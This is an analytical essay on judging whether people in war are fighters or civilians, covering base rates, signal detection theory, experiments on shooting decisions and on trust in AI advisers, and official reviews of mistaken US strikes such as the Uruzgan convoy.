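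The cue is quite informative, since a fighter is 20 times as likely as a civilian to show it, but the base rate of fighters is low, at one for every 19 civilians. With the same cue, p would be 95% if half the adults were fighters and 9% if only 5 in 1,000 were. The cue alone would justify an attack at the 90% threshold only if at least about 31% of the adults were fighters.

People often overlook the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on software that looks for damage in structures, warns that the fallacy is especially common when a system searches for something rare. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) illustrates the effect of a low base rate. It defends a program that sorted photographs of men's faces into criminals and non-criminals. The program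 flagged 89% of the convicted men and 7% of the others. Even if those rates held outside the laboratory, a flagged man would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal, given the 0.36% crime rate the paper uses for China.

Odds make it easier to add more evidence. Before anyone looks for the cue, the odds that an adult in the town is a fighter are 1 to 19. The cue's likelihood ratio is the share of fighters who show it divided by the share of civilians who do, here 80/4, or 20. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 19, a probability of 51%, as before. Kaplow (2024), who applies likelihood ratios to legal burdens of proof, notes that they are much more familiar in medicine than in law. Some evidence adds little. If 500 of the adults are men and all the fighters are among them, being a man has a likelihood ratio of only about 2 and raises p from 5% to 10%.

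Suppose that half the fighters and 5% of the civilians have phoned a number linked to the insurgents. This cue has a likelihood ratio of 10. If it is independent of the night trips, someone who shows both cues has odds of 200 to 19 of being a fighter, so p is about 91%. About 22 people show both cues, and 2 of them are civilians.

But the number might belong to a mechanic whose garage is on the mined road. Civilians who drive there at night would then be much more likely than other civilians to have phoned him. If 25% of them have, the phone call has a likelihood ratio of only 2 among people who make the trips, and p is about 68%. An analyst who still multiplied the odds by 10 would report 91%, but nearly a third of the people on his list would be civilians.

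Schmitt and Schauss say that an identification is more certain when several intelligence sources point to the same person. The amount of added certainty depends on whether the sources are independent, since two informants repeating one rumour add little to what either says alone. The planners in Mosul would have made a similar mistake if they counted the suspected base next door and the "access control" at the gate as separate evidence, because an ordinary gate probably looked guarded partly because they suspected the base.

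With a 90% threshold, soldiers may spare more or fewer than nine fighters for every civilian they attack. If they attack only people who show both cues, and the cues are independent, they spare 30 fighters and attack about 2 civilians, a ratio of about 16 to 1. If 80% of fighters and 8% of civilians had phoned the number, the likelihood ratio would still be 10, but soldiers would spare 18 fighters and attack 3 civilians, a ratio of about 6 to 1. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) makes the same point about trials, where the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends not only on the standard of proof but also on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell.

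The list of 22 also raises the earlier problem of repeated attacks, since an officer who attacks everyone on it can expect to kill two civilians even though each person passes the threshold. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that moral thresholds lead to paradoxes in cases like this. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* that a threshold avoids the paradoxes if it rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. A man on the list can object to the risk that he is innocent, and attacks on the other 21 do not increase that risk. This makes the threshold consistent, but an army still has to decide how many civilians it is prepared to kill over a campaign.

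### What "90% accurate" can mean

Suppose an army buys software that its maker describes as 90% accurate at finding fighters, and uses it in a town where 2% of the adults are fighters. If the software is wrong about 10% of fighters and 10% of civilians, then among 1,000 adults it flags 18 of the 20 fighters and 98 of the 980 civilians, so only about 16% of the people flagged are fighters.

If the figure means instead that 10% of the people flagged are civilians, software that flags 18 fighters would flag only 2 civilians. An officer who assumed this meaning when the other applied would have 49 times as many civilians on his list as he expected. Anyone interpreting the error rate of about 10% reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants, needs to know which meaning applies.

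Accuracy can also mean the share of all judgements that are correct, which is even less informative. A program that called everyone in this town a civilian would be 98% accurate. In the town with 50 fighters, judging by night trips classifies 952 of 1,000 adults correctly, only two more than calling everyone a civilian would.

If 90% of the people on a list are fighters, that figure is an average, and the likelihood for each person can be higher or lower. A list of 100 people could contain 80 who are each 97.5% likely to be fighters and 20 who are each only 60% likely. Soldiers applying a 90% threshold to each person would have to leave those 20 alone.

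Intelligence reports may give no number. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) quotes Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, who warned that words such as "probable" are known to cause misunderstanding and said analysts should use numerical probabilities or odds. A planner who reads that a man is "probably" a fighter can't tell whether the analyst meant 55% or 95%.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

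Someone can make fewer mistaken attacks by getting better at recognising fighters or by becoming more reluctant to call anyone a fighter. Signal detection theory, which Scurich traces to Second World War radar work, measures these separately. It treats evidence as a matter of degree, so observers in the example could score how suspicious each person's night trips are. Fighters score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap.

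Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the score above which an observer says "fighter". It is 0 if it lies midway between the two averages, and higher if the observer demands stronger evidence.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why a simple accuracy score does not separate the ability to tell old faces from new ones from the readiness to say "old". In his example, two people try to recognise faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98% but mistakes 50%. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2, because the second person is no worse at telling the faces apart and just says "old" more readily.

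d′ is the difference between the two rates' z-scores, which are their positions on a normal curve. For the night trips, 80% becomes 0.84 and 4% becomes −1.75, so d′ is about 2.6. The criterion is minus the average of the two z-scores, or about 0.45, which means the observers already lean slightly towards saying "civilian".

A doubt rule tells observers to lean further that way. It moves the criterion and leaves sensitivity unchanged, with these results for the town:

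| Criterion (c) | Fighters flagged, of 50 | Civilians flagged, of 950 | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 93 | 33% |
| 0.45 | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| 1.3 | 25 | 4 to 5 | 85% |
| 2.0 | 12 | fewer than 1 | 96% |

A 90% threshold would put the criterion at about 2.0, where even the least suspicious person flagged has a 90% chance of being a fighter. This protects nearly all the civilians, but soldiers would leave 38 of the 50 fighters alone. Better evidence could help soldiers identify more fighters without endangering more civilians. If new sensors or local informants raised d′ to 4, soldiers using the same 90% threshold would identify 38 fighters instead of 12, and they would still flag fewer than one civilian on average.

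These figures rely on both groups' scores following normal curves with the same spread. Wixted notes that real data often don't fit this assumption, and the resulting errors could be large at strict criteria, where the calculation depends on the few civilians who look most like fighters.

Observers may also shift the criterion toward shooting when they are less certain, although a doubt rule would have them hold back. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* reports a shooting experiment in which military personnel were worse at telling enemies from friendly targets, and readier to shoot, when the camouflage patterns were less clear.

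### When to keep watching

Soldiers can often keep watching instead of deciding at once, just as doctors can sometimes order a test before deciding on treatment. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, showed that a doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the higher one.

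More information is useful only if it could change the decision. The National Academies describe an exercise test that would put a patient's probability of disease at 98% if the result were abnormal and 76% if it were normal. A doctor who would treat at 76% has no reason to order the test. In the town, soldiers with a 90% threshold would not attack someone who makes night trips, since p is 51%. Checking phone records could change that decision if the two cues are independent, but not if they overlap enough to limit p to 68%. Even if the cues are independent, checking would help little, because attacking at 91% is barely better than holding fire.

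Watching longer is much more valuable when soldiers are about to shoot. Let w be the chance that a fighter escapes or attacks while they watch, and s the chance that watching would reveal a civilian to be one. Assume that it never makes a fighter look innocent. Soldiers should then keep watching if:

s × (1 − p) × C > w × p × F

For someone who shows both independent cues, p is 91%, which is above the threshold for attacking. If watching would clear half of the civilians in that position, soldiers should still wait unless a fighter would have more than a 43% chance of escaping or attacking in the meantime. If they watch and nothing clears the person, p rises to about 95%.

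The company commander in Paktika waited two minutes after authorising warning shots. Suppose a longer watch would have given a bomber a one in twenty chance of escaping and cleared half of all innocent diggers. With C still nine times F, the commander should have shot only if he was about 99% sure. With a one in five chance of escape, he would have needed to be about 96% sure.

But watching from the post might have cleared far fewer than half, because nobody there could see the irrigation trench. Walking down to look would have revealed much more but exposed the squad to an ambush, a danger that belongs on the right-hand side of the formula. Watching also tends to become less useful over time, as soldiers see more of the same behaviour.

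Schmitt and Schauss hold that the legal duty to verify continues even after an attacker is sure enough to treat someone as a lawful target. As long as more than speculative doubt remains, he must use any feasible means that could resolve it. They count danger to troops, lost opportunities and the use of scarce equipment as drawbacks of a precaution, but call it infeasible only if those drawbacks are excessive compared with the risk to civilians. Read literally, this requires soldiers to keep watching in some cases where the expected drawbacks of waiting slightly outweigh the benefits.

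## Experiments and surveys on human judgement

The threshold formula shows how sure soldiers should be before they attack, but not what people do when they can't tell who someone is. Researchers have studied this behaviour using imagined air strikes, simulated gunfights and advice from machines. Few of their experiments involve serving soldiers, and fewer still test judgements about a status that nobody can see.

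### The unidentified person in the farmhouse

*What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five studies with 2,204 participants, all about a military pilot who can bomb a dangerous enemy but would also kill a bystander. In the first version, 464 Americans read about a US pilot in Iraq who has followed an Islamic State chemical-weapons maker to a farmhouse where there is already a second person. The pilot can fire a missile and kill both, or let both live. Each participant read one of seven descriptions of the second person. The share who said the pilot should fire was 24.2% when he was an innocent civilian farmer, 77.9% when he was another Islamic State soldier, and 58.5% when participants learned nothing about him.

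Participants' support for firing in the unidentified person's case was nearly two-thirds of the way from their support in the farmer's case to their support in the soldier's. If they had followed the doubt rule, they would have answered the same way for the unidentified person as for the farmer. They also rated the unidentified person as more deserving of death than any other bystander except the soldier.

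Many of them seem to have assumed that he was an enemy. When the researchers asked 93 people directly in 2021, 61% thought he belonged to the Islamic State, and the average estimate of the chance was 58%. People who supported firing put it at 71%, and the rest at 46%. This gap could mean that some people supported the strike because they thought he was an enemy, or that some decided he was an enemy because they wanted to support the strike.

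Danielson and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased estimate for someone who knows nothing about the bystander, but ignorance does not make two possibilities equally likely. In the town with 50 fighters among 1,000 adults, the right estimate for a stranger is 5%. The man in the farmhouse isn't a random stranger, though, because a weapons maker chose to go where he was. An estimate of 58% could therefore be too high or too low, and because the case is invented, there is no true answer to check it against. The departure from the doubt rule is clearer, because that rule governs how people should treat someone, whatever they guess about him.

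In the second study, 297 people each read a scenario that gave the chance that the bystander was an Islamic State member, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Support for the strike rose with that chance. It was 26% at a 40% chance and 40% or 44% at a 50% chance (the paper gives both figures). Even when the bystander was certainly a civilian, 30% supported the strike. These figures are rough, because each version had fewer than 30 readers on average.

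The researchers also asked whether the unknown person would be an appropriate target if he were alone in the farmhouse. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 1.9, compared with 6.0 for the Islamic State leader who was the pilot's target. So most participants did not think the pilot could target the man himself. They accepted his death as a side effect, apparently giving it less weight because he might have been an enemy. In law that is a question of proportionality, and a pilot who followed the doubt rule would have to count him fully as a civilian. The participants did reverse the legal default, but their answers are evidence of how much weight people give an unidentified life, and much weaker evidence of whom they would aim at.

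Loyalty to their own side doesn't seem to explain the Americans' answers. In the third study, half of the 203 participants read about a bystander in a war between two invented countries, Nibia and the Sorovia Federation, while the others read about one in Iraq. About half of each group thought the bystander was a combatant. Support for firing did not differ significantly between the groups, although the sample was too small to establish that it was equal.

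The fourth study shows a different mistake. The bystander was now a reporter, either Iraqi or Swedish, who wrote either to inform the world about the Islamic State or to support it. His nationality made no difference to the 579 participants, but they were far more willing to kill the supporter. In the first study, too, about half had supported firing when the bystander was a devout Muslim who agreed with the group's extremism. Neither bystander was described as a fighter. In the ICRC's reading of the law, a propagandist for an armed group remains a civilian, so the pilot would have to give both reporters' lives the same weight. The participants based their judgements on the bystander's sympathies, so better intelligence about the supporter would not have corrected them.

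Danielson and colleagues found that a belief in "total war" predicted these answers. They measured it by asking how strongly participants agreed with ten statements such as "In war, everything and anything is fair game." People who agreed more were more willing to bomb, whoever the bystander was. They considered the innocent reporter no more deserving of death than other participants did, but they were more willing to sacrifice him.

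British participants answered differently. In the last study, only 32.5% of those who read about the unidentified person supported firing, and 37% thought he belonged to the Islamic State, so not everyone who thinks about war presumes guilt. The British participants also agreed less with total war, which may explain the difference, though a correlation can't establish that.

It is unclear how far these results apply to soldiers. The participants were members of the public at their computers, with no rules of engagement and no lawyer to consult. They also had only two options, whereas a real crew might wait for the weapons maker to leave the house. Training could make soldiers more careful, but Danielson and colleagues found some evidence that people with military ties were more willing to fire on the unidentified person.

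### Officers who know the rule and still disagree

One experiment included military officers, but it tested proportionality, not status. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries and laypeople to judge how much harm to civilians an attack could justify. The experts and officers understood the principle in the abstract, and their answers followed the relevant facts better than laypeople's did. But neither the experts nor the officers reached reasonable agreement among themselves about the same cases. An earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, also found that judgements about targeted killings responded to relevant facts.

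Three members of the team, including De Wijze and Statman, later argued in *In Bello Proportionality* that experts who disagree this widely can hardly offer practical guidance. They suggested looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do.

Part of this finding also applies to judgements of status. "Reasonable certainty" is as abstract as "excessive", and even officers who all know the phrase may set different thresholds, since they may weigh the two possible mistakes, attacking a civilian and sparing a fighter, differently. Two patrols with the same evidence and training could then treat the same man differently. However, the experiment does not show that officers are bad at recognising fighters. Officers may disagree about how many civilian deaths are too many simply because their values differ, but whether a man is a fighter is a question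 of fact, so if two officers disagree about it, one of them is wrong.

### Half a second to see a gun

Researchers can count mistakes in experiments on the decision to shoot because they know the right answer. Joshua Correll, an American social psychologist, and his colleagues developed the best-known version. Participants see photographs of Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects, such as phones or wallets, and have less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot".

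In Correll's early studies, people were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and under time pressure they more often shot an unarmed man if he was Black. Police officers his team tested in 2007 showed the same bias in their speed but much less in their decisions. In 2023 Marleen Stelter and colleagues tested police and civilians with targets who looked either white or stereotypically Arab, and found no significant difference in bias between the two groups. Foreign troops at a checkpoint in Iraq or Afghanistan might have similar associations. Because nearly everyone they meet there belongs to the stereotyped group, the bias might make them readier to shoot in general.

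Even professionals make many errors in more realistic tests. *A Reasonable Officer* describes a scenario in which 122 police officers met a man with a knife who was threatening to harm himself. After the man had been shot, a bystander quickly pulled out a phone, pointed it and said he was recording. Twenty-five officers, about one in five, shot the bystander. Fourteen shot the man with the knife while he was a danger only to himself, and five of those fourteen also shot the bystander.

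The odds that an officer shot the man with the knife were 37% higher for each step up in the officer's level of training and 12% higher for each year of service. Officers had not received their training at random, so it may not have caused the difference, but the result counts against assuming that all training helps.

Fear makes people quicker to fire. In the two experiments reported in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, participants, sometimes under threat of an electric shock, faced an opponent who drew either a gun or a phone. The threat made them faster and more accurate when they needed to shoot. In the larger experiment, it also made them shoot more often at the opponent with the phone. This looks mostly like what signal detection theory calls a shift in the criterion, with frightened people requiring less evidence before they fired.

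Gunfire from colleagues has a similar effect. John DeCarlo and colleagues put 169 American police officers through the same scenario in 2024 and chose at random whether two role-players beside each officer would fire. The odds that the officer fired were more than 11 times as high when the role-players did. A soldier could reasonably take a comrade's shots as evidence that the comrade has seen a threat. But if each member of a squad reasons this way, several may fire because of one person's mistake, and their shots can look like independent judgements.

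*Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence about serving troops. It followed 24 American soldiers and marines through a close-combat course. Before and after the course, each man cleared a building containing an armed enemy, an unarmed but aggressive person and an unarmed passive one, using training ammunition that hurts but does not kill. In the first test, every man shot the armed enemy, and seven also shot at least one unarmed person. In the second, nobody shot an unarmed person.

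Between the tests, the men fought one another in pairs. Each man took an average of 69 hits and, immediately afterwards, underestimated that number by an average of 43. Those who had shot an unarmed person in the first test underestimated the hits, the shots and the time by more than the others did. Instructors might use such errors to identify trainees who are not ready, but only seven men had shot an unarmed person in that test, so Biggs and colleagues could not measure the relationship precisely. They estimated that a man one standard deviation worse at judging these numbers had 93 times the odds of shooting an unarmed person, with an uncertainty range from under 2 to over 5,000.

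It is also unclear how much the course itself helped, because the researchers had no comparison group and the men knew by the second test that the building might contain unarmed people. Experiments with German-style video scenarios would be a stronger test if police cadets made more mistakes in them.

*Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2022) compared cadets who practised traditional marksmanship with cadets who learned where to look and what to attend to. The second kind of training improved cadets' decisions. But in a related experiment, *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (2024), both groups scored close to the maximum on decisions about whether to shoot, which left little room for improvement. The group with the newer training did improve in how it carried out its responses.

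Nearly all these experiments test whether people can see a weapon, which a slower or closer look would have settled. A simulator that scores people on telling guns from phones does not measure errors about purpose, like the one in Paktika. It also counts shooting an armed man as correct, although he might be a farmer with a rifle. Error rates from simulators also don't transfer to planners who watch a house for three days, because those planners don't face a half-second deadline.

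### When a machine disagrees

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a judgement that people could not check by looking again. Participants played drone operators and saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible but did not say that its opinions were random.

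In the first experiment, 135 people gave the right answer 72% of the time before hearing from the robot. When it disagreed, they reversed their answers in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In the second, 423 online participants reversed their answers in 67% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Because most first answers were right, changing an answer after a random objection usually meant abandoning a correct answer.

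The robot's physical presence and appearance mattered little. A robot in the room swayed people no more than one on a screen, and a plain machine that showed its assessment in a text box changed almost as many minds as a talking humanoid. Participants changed their minds somewhat less often when they had first judged the people in the image to be civilians, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a game.

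Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants had little chance to discover that the robot's advice was random. If the robot had been as accurate as the people in the first experiment and had made its errors independently of theirs, it would have disagreed with them about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for the random robot. That is a difference of about one disagreement over 12 trials, and nobody told the participants who had been right. Drone crews who never learn whom they have killed would have the same difficulty judging the software that advises them.

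People rely less on a machine when they can check its answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then heard from either an AI system or a human analyst, and changed their answer 23% of the time.

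Horowitz and Kahn looked for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for people who knew a little more and fell to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer is only a rough sign of bias, because the advice was sometimes right.

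For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the rounds where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

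The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that an adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in training, while the young members of the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the difference, but they can't separate its effect from that of the cadets' other training or the three years between the surveys.

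Cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials. Rejecting correct advice can also kill civilians. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

People can compare an aircraft's features with a guide, but they can't do this with a man's role in an armed group. An officer reading a software recommendation about him may therefore be in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants, who had only an uncertain memory to compare with the robot's opinion. Training officers to check the software's recommendation will help only if they have independent evidence to check it against.

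Advice can also change how people weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again, and 16 ended with their original answer.

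Some cadets might have changed their minds only because the researchers asked them again, since the study had no control group that answered repeatedly without advice. The result is still relevant to the threshold for attacking a person of uncertain status, because that threshold depends on a similar trade-off and the cadets' views shifted twice in one sitting. An officer could make the final decision but base it on values adopted from an adviser.

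### How people in war zones draw the line

People who live through a war also judge status, including their own. *The People's Perspectives*, by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an American organisation, draws on 254 interviews: 77 with Somali refugees in Kenya, 62 from Bosnia, 61 from Libya and 54 from Gaza. Truthout's *A Civilian Is a Combatant Is a Civilian Is a Combatant*, an opinion piece against war, describes the results. Interviewees had fought, driven cars, cooked, treated the wounded and posted news on social media. Many had no clear idea which of these activities made them combatants. One said that "there is no line at all". Another described leaving the front to "take a shower, eat some breakfast, play PlayStation" and going back.

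Some of them had taken part to defend themselves or their neighbours, some because they needed money, and others because they had little or no choice. Interviewees said that in practice ethnicity and religion mattered more than whether someone was a civilian. A court employee in Bosnia thought the Geneva Conventions were beautiful on paper but failed when anyone tried to apply them.

Truthout concludes that nobody can distinguish civilians from combatants, so the law must in effect permit killing everyone or no one. The interviews don't support so strong a claim. The man with the PlayStation was plainly taking a direct part in hostilities while he was at the front, whatever he called himself, and a person who cooks for fighters keeps his protection even if he doesn't know he has it. The researchers interviewed people only where they could get access, so their sample can't show how common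 confusion about status is.

The interviews weaken two arguments about who should bear the risk of mistakes. Krebsbach hoped that a broader definition of direct participation would deter civilians from helping fighters, but a rule deters only people who know roughly what it forbids. Bolinger's account of fair signals likewise depends on people knowing which actions will make them look like a threat. If a driver doesn't know which deliveries could make him a lawful target, he has little reason to refuse them.

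Aid workers work hard to be recognised. Sutton (2018), in *The International Humanitarian Actor as ‘Civilian Plus’*, studied them in South Sudan and at training programmes in Europe where they meet soldiers and peacekeepers. She had run a charity's operations in Darfur and seen her colleagues struggle with the distinction between civilians and combatants. In her account, aid workers and soldiers treat civilian status more as a quality that people can gain or lose through their behaviour, appearance and company than as a fixed category.

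Aid workers therefore use emblems and other signs to present themselves as harmless outsiders. They claim to be what Sutton calls "civilian plus", with a special standing that comes from the value of their work. She argues that this reduces everyone without such a claim to a "mere civilian", or even a "civilian minus". The law forbids direct attacks on farmers just as it does on aid workers, but farmers have no emblem to display. If soldiers come to expect one from protected people, they may treat a farmer's lack of an emblem as evidence against him.

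Aid workers direct much of this effort at an imagined observer whom Sutton calls the "phantom local", a combination of armed men, officials and the people receiving aid. They try to predict what this observer will think when he sees them near soldiers or in a military vehicle. They can guess wrong, since a gunman and a hungry villager may interpret the same vehicle differently.

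## Official reviews of mistaken strikes

Researchers who run a shooting experiment know which targets are unarmed, but after a real strike investigators have to find out whether the people hit were civilians. The US military has tried to do this thousands of times since 2001. The files from these inquiries describe decisions by serving soldiers, often about people whose status nobody could see.

Many of the files are administrative investigations, in which a commander appoints an officer to establish what happened. One of these, the inquiry into Naiz Mohamed's death in Paktika, took 40 days. In 2014 the military began using a shorter assessment form because it was receiving too many reports of civilian casualties to investigate each one fully. Congress and the Pentagon have also commissioned studies that compare many incidents. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), by the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway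 and the journalist Azmat Khan, draws on the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. Khan, who investigated coalition air strikes in northern Iraq with Anand Gopal, got the records by suing the Pentagon.

### Who is counted

A review file usually begins with a report that civilians may have been harmed. When soldiers kill a fighter and nobody else is hurt, there is nothing to report, and when they wrongly spare a fighter, they may never learn of it. So the files contain many mistaken attacks, few correct ones, and almost no cases in which soldiers wrongly held fire. Suppose investigators found 50 cases in which soldiers had mistakenly shot someone for digging beside a road. They still wouldn't know whether digging had misled soldiers half the time or one time in a hundred, because nobody counted the correct decisions.

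Official reviews also miss some mistaken attacks, because soldiers who take a civilian for a fighter will normally record a dead fighter unless someone contradicts them. Congress required an independent study of how the Pentagon handles such cases, and researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, conducted more than 80 interviews for it. The resulting report, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), found that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, especially after strikes on buildings, and that officials dismissed reports as not credible without consulting outside sources enough.

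According to a Joint Staff review that McNerney and colleagues cite, outsiders reported 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Mahanty writes that in the war against the Islamic State over the same years, 88% of the incidents the military judged credible came from its own reports. The first figure counts people and the second counts incidents, so both could be right if outsiders tended to report the deadlier strikes. That is plausible, since a drone camera can't show bodies under a collapsed house.

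The totals also depend on how officials classify the dead. In March 2019 American aircraft bombed a group of people at Baghuz, in Syria, and an analyst wrote in a secure chat that "we just dropped on 50 women and children". Hathaway and Khan report that Central Command later counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead. It did not classify another 60 as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. If their status was in doubt, the doubt rule would make all 60 civilians.

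Finley (2026), in *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year*, reports that Central Command included in the Pentagon's 2025 count strikes that had "more likely than not" harmed civilians. However, McNerney and colleagues found that in practice the military demanded stronger evidence than its stated standard. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) points out that the count also leaves out everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

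### Taking a civilian for a fighter

According to the best-known figure from the official studies, misidentification caused about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The figure comes from CNA (2018), an American research organisation that works for the military. CNA defines misidentification as targeting civilians in the mistaken belief that they are military targets, but gives no dates for the figure. Reliable counts of civilian casualties in Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), which called misidentification their primary cause.

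These two findings are less independent than they look. Larry Lewis, a CNA analyst, wrote the 2013 review and co-wrote the RAND study, and CNA's later report relies heavily on his work. His conclusions deserve weight because he had access to classified files that few others have seen, but they come mostly from one research programme. The figure is a share of casualties, so it doesn't mean that soldiers were wrong about half the people they attacked.

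In most of the remaining cases, soldiers aimed at real fighters and hit civilians nearby, whether or not they knew the civilians were there. Smaller bombs and better aim help in these cases, but not when soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter. Lewis wrote in 2013 that the military had put considerable effort into reducing harm to bystanders and less into preventing misidentification.

Hathaway and Khan divide targeting errors into five types:

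- misidentifying the target
- failing to detect civilians
- secondary explosions, when a strike sets off something else that explodes
- civilians entering the area after the weapon's release
- errors in judging proportionality before the strike

Misidentifying someone is a mistake about their status, unlike failing to detect them. The commander at Baghuz had received confirmation that no civilians were in the area, so his error was at least partly a failure to detect them. A single strike can involve both errors, as when a crew mistakes a driver for a bomber and doesn't see the children beside his car.

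CNA describes a misidentification in Kunar Province on 15 May 2011. Soldiers at a mountain post saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge, near a spot the enemy had attacked from before. The enemy had attacked every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers had counted four people, but they killed one girl and wounded four others.

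The week of attacks gave the soldiers good reason to expect another one, but no reason to think that these people were the attackers. The soldiers seem to have interpreted the digging and the sickle as hostile because of the earlier attacks. A missing headscarf had the same innocent explanation as the sickle, so it was not the independent evidence it appeared to be.

In another case, American snipers were working with Afghan forces after a bomb and gunfire had hit an Afghan army vehicle. They shot a man who climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. The Afghan police beside them then realised that he was a local farmer. Lewis notes that operations with Afghan partners tended to harm fewer civilians. That may be because commanders chose easier missions for joint patrols, but partners who know the local people can also identify civilians whom a sniper can't recognise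 through a scope.

Lewis found that when soldiers misidentified civilians, they had often fired in self-defence and based positive identification on perceived hostile intent. They had treated their judgement of what a person was about to do as proof of who the person was. He recommended long-range optics to tell tools from weapons, warning devices to give soldiers more time, and surveillance to establish what normal life in an area looks like.

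### The convoy in Uruzgan

Early on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team was in western Uruzgan Province, waiting for daylight to begin an area search with Afghan soldiers and police. The team received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. A Predator drone then spotted two SUVs driving south towards the team, and the drone's crew, at an air base in Nevada, assumed the SUVs were carrying the attackers. CNA (2014) reconstructed what followed from the military's redacted investigation.

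The crew watched for about three and a half hours. The drivers changed direction several times, stopped so that their passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team. A pickup truck joined them. The crew had no evidence against its occupants and called its status "guilt by association". CNA says this violated both the rules of engagement and the law of war.

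Imagery analysts at another base, in Florida, were watching the same video. They had training in interpreting it that the crew lacked, but they had no direct contact with the team in Afghanistan. The crew passed on the analysts' observations and changed several of them:

| What the analysts reported | What the crew told the team |
|---|---|
| Children, described as "adolescents" | "Teenagers", later "military aged males" |
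| Vehicles apparently leaving the area | Vehicles possibly moving round the team's flank |
| No report of two weapons in one particular vehicle | Analysts had seen two weapons in that vehicle |

The analysts had reported three possible weapons in all, so the crew's sense of danger had some basis. But when the analysts mentioned a child who seemed to be helping an adult man, a crew member replied, "that means he's guilty". Another remark was "I really doubt that 'children' call". Someone hoped aloud that they would get to shoot the truck.

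After further intelligence about a possible ambush, the team called in helicopters, without knowing about the children. The pilots fired missiles and then rockets, and stopped when they saw people in the bright clothing that Afghan women often wear. CNA counts 23 civilian casualties, while *Playing a blinder*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, puts the dead at between 15 and 21.

This is a clear case of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The crew had good reason to be suspicious at first, since the intelligence made it more likely that any vehicle heading towards the team was hostile. But when the vehicles turned away, the crew took that as a sign of hostility too. If soldiers find a vehicle equally suspicious whether it drives towards them or away, they learn nothing from its direction about who is inside. The remarks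 about shooting the truck suggest that some of the crew also wanted the vehicles to be hostile, and more training in reading images would not necessarily change that.

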